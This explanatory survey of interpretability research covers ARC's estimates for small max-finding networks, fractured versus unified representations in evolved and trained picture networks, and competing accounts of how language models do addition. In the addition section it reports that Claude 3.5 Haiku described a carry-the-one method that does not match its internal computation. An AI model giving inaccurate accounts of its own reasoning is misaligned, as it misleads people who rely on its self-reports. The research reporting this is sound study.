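The total may be slightly too high because the third row follows from the second. When only one neuron is on, the ratio between the weights on x and y is the size of one recurrent weight, which ARC had already compared with 1. Without the third row, the total would be about 36 bits.

The other figure in the comparison, the number of bits of optimisation that training supplied, is less certain because ARC didn't measure it. ARC judged 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the weights match closely in the regions where both neurons are on. Measuring the figure directly by drawing random networks would take about 2^40 (a trillion) draws.

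### The network with 32 weights

Checking every region stops working as networks get deeper. With 16 neurons and 10 steps, there are up to 2^145 combinations of neurons being on or off, although many may never occur. Even one bit of surprise per region would add up to far more than the roughly 14,000 bits needed to store the 432 weights at ordinary precision. The bits of optimisation can't exceed that storage size, so a list of regions could never count as full understanding.

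The 32-weight network, which has four neurons and three inputs, is deep enough that ARC looked for something better than a complete list and used approximate symmetries in the weights. If both neurons in the two-neuron network had matching weights, for example, changing the signs of both inputs would swap the neurons' values. We could then work out the three regions where x is negative from the three where x is positive, which would halve the number of checks. In a trained network, the weights match only roughly, which adds some error to the estimate.

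Jacob Hilton of ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network, which is right 98.5% of the time. The estimates rely on different symmetries, need different amounts of computation, and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smallest one.

### The network with 432 weights

The largest of the three networks has 16 neurons, takes 10 inputs and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain some of its neurons using this identity, which rearranges the earlier formula for the larger of two numbers:

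ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 get almost no input from the other 14. Their updates are approximately:

new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

N2 and N4 always add up to the running maximum, the largest of zero and all the inputs so far. This is true at the start, when everything is zero. If it is true at some step with running maximum M, then after the next input x, N2 becomes M and, by the identity, N4 becomes max(x, M) − M. Their sum is now max(x, M), the new running maximum, so it stays true at every later step. N2 therefore contains the maximum from one step earlier, and N4 contains the amount by which the latest input raised it.

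Neurons 6 and 7 use these values:

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

Since N2 + N4 is the running maximum, N7 becomes the maximum of all the inputs, minus the latest one. N2 alone is one step out of date, so N6 becomes the maximum of all the inputs *except the second-to-last*, minus the latest one. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum. Neuron 1 extends the pattern:

new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

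Subtracting N7 from N6 cancels the input subtracted in both, and adding N2 + N4 cancels the running maximum, leaving the earlier leave-one-out maximum. One step later, the missing input is third from last, so N1 contains the maximum of the other inputs, again with the latest input subtracted.

For the sequence 3, 5, 2, 4, these updates give:

| Input | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
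| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, N7 is 1 because the maximum, 5, is one more than the latest input. N1 is 0, so without the third-from-last input the maximum would be 4. Leaving out any other number wouldn't change the maximum, so that input must be the largest number, and the second-largest is 4.

These five neurons explain only part of the network's behavior. All their maxima include zero, so they can't generally identify a second-largest number that is negative, which occurs in about 1% of random sequences of ten numbers. The five neurons have 85 of the network's 432 incoming weights. Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC has no comparable formulas for them. Its existing formulas are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore hasn't been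 able to use this partial explanation to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

### Networks built by hand

ARC also used what it learned to build a network by hand for each version of the task. All three are more accurate than the trained ones:

| Trained network | Inputs | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons, 10 weights | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 neurons, 32 weights | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
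| 16 neurons, 432 weights | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

As with Wolfram's hand-built rule arrays, the readable solution can be larger. The hand-built network for ten inputs uses 22 neurons to form all ten leave-one-out maxima. A network of the same design and size has 726 weights.

In the smallest case, the trained network is very close to the readable solution, only less precise. In the largest, part of the trained network resembles the hand-built one, but ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. The hand-built network therefore shows that a readable solution exists, but does not show that training found it.

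The trained network may be harder to read because it has too few neurons to keep ten leave-one-out maxima separate. Elhage and colleagues' networks similarly overlapped their features when they had too few dimensions. Training several networks with 22 or more neurons would test this. Those networks might not be any easier to read, though, since Méloux and colleagues found that wider XOR networks had many more possible explanations.

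### Attempts by readers

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Two readers described their progress in the comments on ARC's post.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Their input from the previous step is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some cases. It fits ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the second-largest number when the largest is left out, and the largest otherwise. The reader had not yet examined ten of the other neurons or found how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

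The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. When Keane set every input except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. Disabling almost any neuron lowered it dramatically, so the network has little redundancy. Keane found that the neurons' combined values move along a spiral with each step, and that the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. This is a little like the circles in modular addition, except that the angle represents time. An adjustment about a quarter as large helps the network determine whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

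Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large input. This tells us whether each ReLU passes its input on or blocks it, so we can combine all the later steps into one matrix. Each choice of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers needs its own matrix, so a sequence of ten needs 90.

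This is much shorter than a list of every region, but the formula uses only the two largest numbers. The network makes no mistakes on sequences where the other eight are zero, so the formula leaves out whatever causes the 4.7% error rate on ordinary sequences, and an accuracy estimate has to account for those errors.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC's main progress on estimation in 2026 has been with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward networks with random weights and estimated their average output without running them on any inputs.

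In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero and has standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The method calculates these averages and the correlations between neurons layer by layer. For more precision, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

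For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases, it needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

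ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains why this doesn't yet work for trained networks. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply that information as advice, updated at each step of training. Its public estimation contest also uses random networks.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of using structure in this way. He says good toy examples would be a big success and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

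The result for random networks also shows that a mechanistic estimate can be good even when people can't understand the mechanism. Nobody can describe the steps by which a random network arrives at a particular output, but the average is predictable. *Competing with sampling* accepts that what ARC calls an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it.

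### Is the network really that hard to understand?

ARC's standard is at least part of the reason for the failure on the 432-weight network. Someone who knows only that the network finds the second-largest number would predict an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. Estimating the accuracy from about 20 random sequences typically gives an error of the same size. To be more accurate than a larger sample, an explanation has to predict how often the network is wrong, so it must cover the untidy details that most explanations leave out.

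Researchers have usually accepted a looser standard than this. Nanda and colleagues, for example, tested their modular addition algorithm by measuring the loss on actual inputs. ARC mentions modular addition as earlier work aimed at full understanding, but it doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by its own stricter standard. By the looser one, the 432-weight network is already partly understood.

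Still, the network itself seems complicated. Most of its neurons have dense connections, nearly all of them matter, and Keane found signs of two ways of encoding the answer, depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. The task is easy to state and has a readable solution, so Lillicrap and Kording's explanation, that the complexity comes from the world, doesn't apply. This gives Wolfram some support, but it isn't evidence of computational irreducibility, because predicting the answer for any one sequence takes only ten short steps. The difficulty is in summarising what happens across all possible sequences.

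Some small recurrent networks are easier to understand. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automatically turns trained recurrent networks into Python code, which succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. The program converts a network into a machine with a finite number of states. This probably wouldn't suit a network that has to remember a running maximum, because the maximum can take any value.

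Lack of effort may also be part of the reason. ARC says it has put substantial effort into this network, but it thinks researchers have neglected slightly complex models in favour of partly understanding very large ones. Two readers found structure in the network that ARC's post did not describe, so there is probably more to find.

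## Two networks that draw the same picture

ARC's hand-built networks differed from the trained ones in accuracy and, in the largest case, in size. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using pairs of networks with the same layout and nearly identical outputs. People evolved one network in each pair by choosing pictures they liked, and gradient descent trained the other to reproduce the final picture.

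Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image. The technical name is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. Its neurons use several different activation functions, some of which make regular patterns easy to produce. One is a bell curve:

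Gaussian(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

The neuron outputs 0.56 for both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything the network computes from that output and y is the same on the left and the right. A sine function produces repeating stripes in a similar way.

These networks are useful for our question because the picture shows what the network does with every input. We can also record one hidden neuron's output at each pixel and display the values as a second picture, the neuron's map. Nobody could draw such a complete map for a neuron in a language model, because the model has far too many possible inputs.

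### Breeding pictures and copying them

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. It showed a user 15 pictures, the user picked one or more as parents, and the site produced the next 15 by mutating the parents' networks. The networks began small and grew as mutations added neurons and connections; mutations could also change weights. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with the ancestry of 9,758 published images.

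Picbreeder had no fixed target. A user breeding an egg might notice that one of its offspring looked like a teapot and pursue that instead.

Kumar and colleagues chose a skull, a butterfly and an apple from this collection. They first randomized the skull network's weights, kept its irregular wiring, and trained it to reproduce the skull. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. They then rebuilt the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation, adding neurons to carry values unchanged between layers. They randomized this version's weights too, and after 100,000 training steps on all 256 × 256 pixels, it drew a skull that looks the same as the original. The extra connections apparently help the search, as Wolfram suggested for rule arrays.

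### Inside the two skulls

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The layered version contains only 24 distinct maps, and the rest are copies passed forward to a later layer.

The trained network's maps are a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull. The finished picture is symmetric, but none of the 12 layers before the output represents the two sides as symmetric.

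The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture for each new value. In the evolved network, changing one weight alters how far the mouth opens and changing another makes the skull wink, but the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, the same kind of change distorts the image and almost always breaks its symmetry.

The other two pictures gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple without changing anything else. In the trained version, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem, and one that changes the background also changes the stem's colour.

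Kumar and colleagues chose which of these examples to print. They say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the full set for readers to check.

### Fractured and factored

Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts do what one part could do, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent properties apart. They compare the fractured kind to code full of copy-pasted passages, and the unified kind to a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

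A one-dimensional picture shows what fracture means. Suppose brightness should increase evenly from the centre towards both edges. Here are two ways to compute it:

unified = 3·|x|

fractured = 3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

The two formulas give the same output for every x. If we change the 3 in the first formula to 4, both sides get brighter. If we change only the first 3 in the second formula, only the right side gets brighter.

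Both formulas are easy to read, so a fractured network can still be legible. But its description is longer, because each copy needs its own explanation. Like the two XOR networks, the two skull networks respond differently to interventions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as this gap between matching on observations and matching under interventions.

The trained network might contain the same tidy parts in a form that single neurons don't show, as with superposition. To check, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's values vary most, and drew a map for each direction. The maps looked slightly better organised but were still far less organised than the evolved network's. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which neurons we treat as basic. The evolved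 network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still broke up.

This makes a hidden tidy version less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a general-purpose method could also have missed the waves in Nanda and colleagues' network.

### Why the histories might matter

Kumar and colleagues favor an explanation based on the order in which the networks acquired their regularities. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared well before anything like a skull. Once later neurons depend on a symmetric one, most changes to those later neurons keep the picture symmetric. Gradient descent instead works on the whole skull from the start, and its loss doesn't reward using the same weights for both sides.

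The gradual growth of the networks may also help, since a very small network has little room to draw each side separately. But growth doesn't seem to be enough. Kumar and colleagues report that *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) used the same growing method but made Picbreeder images the explicit target, and that the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This is the best evidence that the fixed target matters, although a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured.

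Changing goals also produced separate modules in Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits, but Kashtan and Alon designed those goals to share subproblems, while Picbreeder users followed whatever interested them.

Human choice could have contributed in two ways. People tend to like symmetry, so they may have picked it early. They also saw 15 mutated pictures at every step, and a network whose mutants were all a mess would have had few descendants. Picbreeder therefore indirectly selected for networks that change in meaningful ways when their weights change, which is the property the weight test measures. Training by gradient descent involved no such selection. Wolfram's automata also became simpler when he selected them for surviving disturbances.

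Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models that interpret images in place of the human users, and gave the models no target picture. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull evolved by these models changes smoothly when its network is disturbed. This skull is less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but its properties are less cleanly separated than those of the human-evolved skull. The result is some evidence that the process can work without people making the choices, though it comes from a single skull and the models learned from human data.

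None of these experiments varies one factor while holding the others constant. Another, simpler difference between the two networks is that the layered copy of the evolved network has zeros wherever the original had no connection, while the trained network starts with random weights throughout. The training that Kumar and colleagues describe has no weight decay or connection cost to remove unneeded weights. Such penalties mattered both for modular addition and for the retina networks that Clune had studied earlier.

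### Adding a penalty for disorder

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether gradient descent can find more orderly networks if the loss rewards them. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original paper, so the test isn't independent. They trained a new network to draw the butterfly in the ordinary way and again got irregular maps that don't follow its symmetry.

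They then trained the drawing network alongside a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. In one version, the UFO compresses each neuron's map of 65,536 values into two numbers and rebuilds an approximation of the map from them. The drawing network's loss includes the reconstruction error, so training favors maps that compress well. The method rescales every map first, because otherwise the drawing network could reduce the error just by making its values smaller. The UFO learns only from the quarter of each map that it already rebuilds best. This stops it from adapting to the disorderly parts, so the drawing network has to change instead.

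The best results had much more regular and symmetric maps, though they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. The results also depended on the random starting weights. So regular maps don't require open-ended search, but training with an ordinary loss doesn't reliably produce them.

Many of the maps in this version are near-copies of one another. Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as part of fracture, so regular maps don't guarantee a unified representation. Changing one weight at a time would show whether the copies vary together.

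Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay alone, the network typically took 98,000 training steps to get at least 99% of the unseen problems right. Adding a UFO that compressed attention patterns cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the typical time fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs didn't succeed within four million steps.

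This is the best evidence so far that encouraging regular internal patterns can improve generalisation. It also counts against Wolfram's trade-off between performance and understanding, at least for this task. However, the comparison counts training steps, and each step with a UFO requires extra computation. In some versions, even a UFO with fixed random weights made learning two to three times faster. Part of the benefit therefore comes from restricting the network's values to a few dimensions, rather than from learning what good patterns look like.

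### What three pictures can show

The main limitation of the original experiment is that each network learns only one picture and trains on every pixel of it, so there are no unseen examples on which the fractured network could do worse. Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture should harm generalisation, creativity and later learning, but the skull experiment doesn't test this directly. The weight test shows which pictures lie close to the skull when we change the network, but it does not show whether a network with better neighbouring pictures will learn better.

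Training on one picture also does little to favor a general rule about skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might become unified, perhaps through something like grokking, and they suggest testing this in future work. But they argue that plentiful data wouldn't help at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are always scarce.

Three pictures are also a small sample from a collection of thousands, and the researchers chose well-known ones. But they cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found well-separated controls to be common in Picbreeder networks. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on all three pictures and still found disorder. In the ReLU network that draws the skull, fine patterns run through the hidden layers and cancel out at the end, much like the tangled way of finding the larger of two numbers.

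They judged both the maps and the effects of weight changes by eye. The contrast is large enough that this probably doesn't matter for the skull, but it makes intermediate cases hard to rank. Sheppard and colleagues mention a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation, a measure of how much an image changes from pixel to pixel, to the neurons' maps. A score like this can detect fine, irregular patterns, but it can miss a smooth map that mixes the stem with the apple.

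The comparison shows that a simple picture and a precise target aren't enough to produce a mechanism we can understand. This target specifies three colour values at each of 65,536 pixels, so it is far stricter than the rows of coloured cells that made Wolfram's automata orderly. The trained network had many more adjustable connections than the evolved one, so it may not have needed to use the picture's regularities.

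### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the hope that good internal representations develop by themselves as models get larger. As an example, they cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we observe.

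Huh and colleagues survey many reports that different networks have come to represent data more similarly over time. They also show that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues test whether two models place the same data points close together.

For example, we could give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, we list the ten others that produce the most similar internal values in the vision model, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If the two lists share three items, the score for that photograph is 0.3, whereas two unrelated models would average about 0.01.

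Other researchers have questioned both the measurement and its interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the link between performance and similarity appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the technical evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as models grow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the models agree but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events in the world isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

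Even if the convergence is real, it doesn't contradict the skull result. The nearest-neighbour score compares the positions of data points, not the steps that produced them. It would show almost perfect agreement between the outputs of the two skull networks. Large models could also converge on the same fractured mechanisms, since they often learn from similar data by similar methods.

### Looking for fracture in larger models

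Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence.

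These failures are consistent with separate mechanisms for similar tasks, but they don't prove that the mechanisms are separate. A model could use one shared mechanism and still fail because an earlier step gives it bad information about chickens. The trained skull network makes no visible mistakes even without a shared mechanism, so success doesn't prove that a model has one.

Evidence from inside a network is stronger. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis, by jylin04, Karvonen and others, of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model tracks the board using many local rules. Under one such rule, if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. A person would learn one rule for capturing pieces and apply it anywhere on the board.

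*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points the other way. It describes small transformers trained on sequences from sources with known structure, some built from independent parts. In one case, a network could represent every combination of the parts jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or each part separately, which takes 10. Five parts with three states each would give these figures, since 3^5 − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10. The paper reports that transformers learn the separate form. But it defines "factored" by how a layer's values are arranged, so a network could pass this test and still break up when someone changes one of its weights.

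Sheppard and colleagues think the evidence from current language models is mixed. Researchers have found that these models represent counting, colours and days of the week in smooth, regular shapes. But GPT-5's instruction-following fell by 18.3% when experimenters reworded prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have more unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and more fractured representations of other topics, and say the field needs better measures of fracture.

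## How language models add numbers

Most of the networks in earlier sections learned a single task. A language model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, and sums are a small part of that text. Training doesn't score addition separately, so gradient descent improves the model's arithmetic only as far as that helps it predict text.

Many language models can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Three teams have looked inside such models to find out how, and their descriptions sound very different. One found two parallel paths, another found numbers arranged on a helix, and the third found thousands of narrow rules.

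Most of these models can't directly use the method that children learn, adding one column of digits at a time. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, reads each number up to 361 as a single token. The token for 36 doesn't show that the number ends in 6, so the network has to learn this.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to stand in for the model's neurons. This network has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can often name what a feature responds to. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered each later one, discarded the weak connections, and grouped similar features.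 The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output.

To label the features involved in addition, researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a grid with one number along each axis. A feature for "the sum is near 92" makes a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same along a diagonal. A feature that depends only on the last digits makes a pattern that repeats every ten squares.

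The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. On this path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. There, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5.

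Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer has to be 95. This method has no separate carrying step. Someone who adds 3 and 5 in the tens column has to remember the extra 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, but the rough path works with approximate values of the full numbers, so its estimate already includes that 1.

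The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums in a different way.

The feature for a 6 and a 9 is part of an addition table for single digits. A full table has 55 entries if order is ignored, compared with thousands for all two-digit sums. The same feature is also active in text with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, which again involves adding 36 and 59. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed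 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

This reuse may help explain why a separate addition table forms. Kashtan and Alon's evolved circuits developed separate parts for operations that two goals shared, and a language model similarly needs to add 6 and 9 in many kinds of text.

### The same sum on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how models store numbers. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

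After GPT-J's first layer, the internal values for a number a were close to a combination of nine quantities. One is a itself, which gives a straight line. The others are the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, which give four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add two numbers, the network can add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

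| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is close to 95 or 195 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles help separate neighbouring answers, which are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle. The line separates 95 from 195.

If a network could store numbers precisely, it could add them using only a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line is enough for GPT-J by fitting one to its internal values and adding along it. The line explained 99.7% of the variation, but for answers up to 100, adding along it was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

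To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced the internal values for that number with values calculated from the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real internal values for the original number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the helix's success isn't explained just by its formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

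They then traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

How GPT-J computes the helix for a + b is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the neurons multiply sines and cosines, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix by itself doesn't show that the model uses the Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b. The evidence that GPT-J stores and uses these waves is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock to produce them.

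The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model's answer was a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The researchers think these errors come from the final step, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also score well when the answer is 95. A failure to carry seems less likely, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Haiku's two paths would produce the same kind of mistake if the last digit was right but the estimate of size was wrong.

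### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what individual neurons do when GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 perform the four arithmetic operations on numbers up to 300. Their main results are for Llama3-8B.

The researchers first used interchange interventions to find which parts of the model affect its answers. For addition, six attention heads and the layers of neurons were enough. They then narrowed the second half of the network to about 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 for each operation.

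Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an input or the result has certain digits or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or when the two inputs are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

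No rule is enough to find the answer, but their effects add up. Here is how three rules that apply to 36 + 59 might vote, if each adds one point to every answer it allows:

| Possible answer | Between 90 and 99 | Ends in 5 | Leaves 2 after division by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 92 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 65 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the real model, many more neurons take part, and their votes have different strengths. Some neurons respond to only one of the inputs, and these often pass information to later neurons instead of voting directly for an answer.

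A program compared each neuron with a list of possible rules and counted a match if the problems that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The researchers inspected neurons from the other 9% and found no clear pattern in them.

Researchers tested the rules by removing neurons. Switching off every neuron that matched a rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%. The effect was usually smaller on other problems. In a second test, they chose which neurons to remove for each problem based on the rules that applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen important neurons lowered it much less.

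Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training show how the rules develop. Rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest point when it could do arithmetic well, and it acquired its final set gradually. There was no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced, whereas in modular addition memorisation came first.

### Different levels or different mechanisms?

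Both papers present these as competing accounts. Nikankin and colleagues describe earlier evidence of waves in language models as only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a definite algorithm and contrast it with the heuristics. But both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they agree that a few attention heads bring the two numbers together and that a small share of the neurons in the middle and late layers then produces the answer. Nikankin and colleagues could read GPT-J's answer from its internal values starting at layer 17, one of the layers where Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix for a + b forming.

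A neuron that reads a helix can also behave like a rule. Suppose its input is

cos(2π(a + b − 95)/10)

This is 1 when a + b ends in 5, and at most 0.81 otherwise. If the neuron ignores inputs below 0.9, it follows the rule "the result ends in 5". With 100 in place of 10, the same threshold gives a neuron that is active for sums from 88 to 102. It is also active for sums about 100 away, unless it uses the straight line to rule them out. We could describe these two neurons as reading a helix, as two heuristics, or as parts of two paths, one for the last digit and one for rough size.

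Much of the disagreement is therefore about the level of description. The helix describes how the network stores numbers, the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them, and the attribution graph groups similar responses into paths. The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues found in modular addition similarly connect waves and sets of answers.

Some differences remain. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are equal depends on a − b, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for neurons uses only a, b and a + b. Their formula covers only numbers below 100, and they found signs that GPT-J stores three-digit numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues included numbers up to 300, so they may have found rules that the helix account was not meant to cover.

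We shouldn't assume that every model adds in the same way. The helix for a + b explained Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified algorithms. They note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look unlike those in GPT-J. The helix also did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, do integer division or solve a simple equation. So the accounts overlap most for two-digit addition in GPT-J.

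### How much each account explains

Each team reports a figure for how well its method works, but the figures measure different things:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama3-8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Unit of explanation | Single neurons | Stored numbers, then neurons | Features of a replacement network |
| Main figure | 91% of important neurons match a rule | Formulas give about 75% of the performance of the real neuron inputs | Satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts of all kinds |
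| Main gap | Which problems the model gets wrong | How the network forms the helix for a + b | Attention, and activity that no feature captures |

Nikankin and colleagues also report that their circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. This means the chosen parts of the network are nearly sufficient when they run as usual, but it doesn't show whether the rules correctly describe those parts. Their later tests remove neurons instead of replacing them with the rules.

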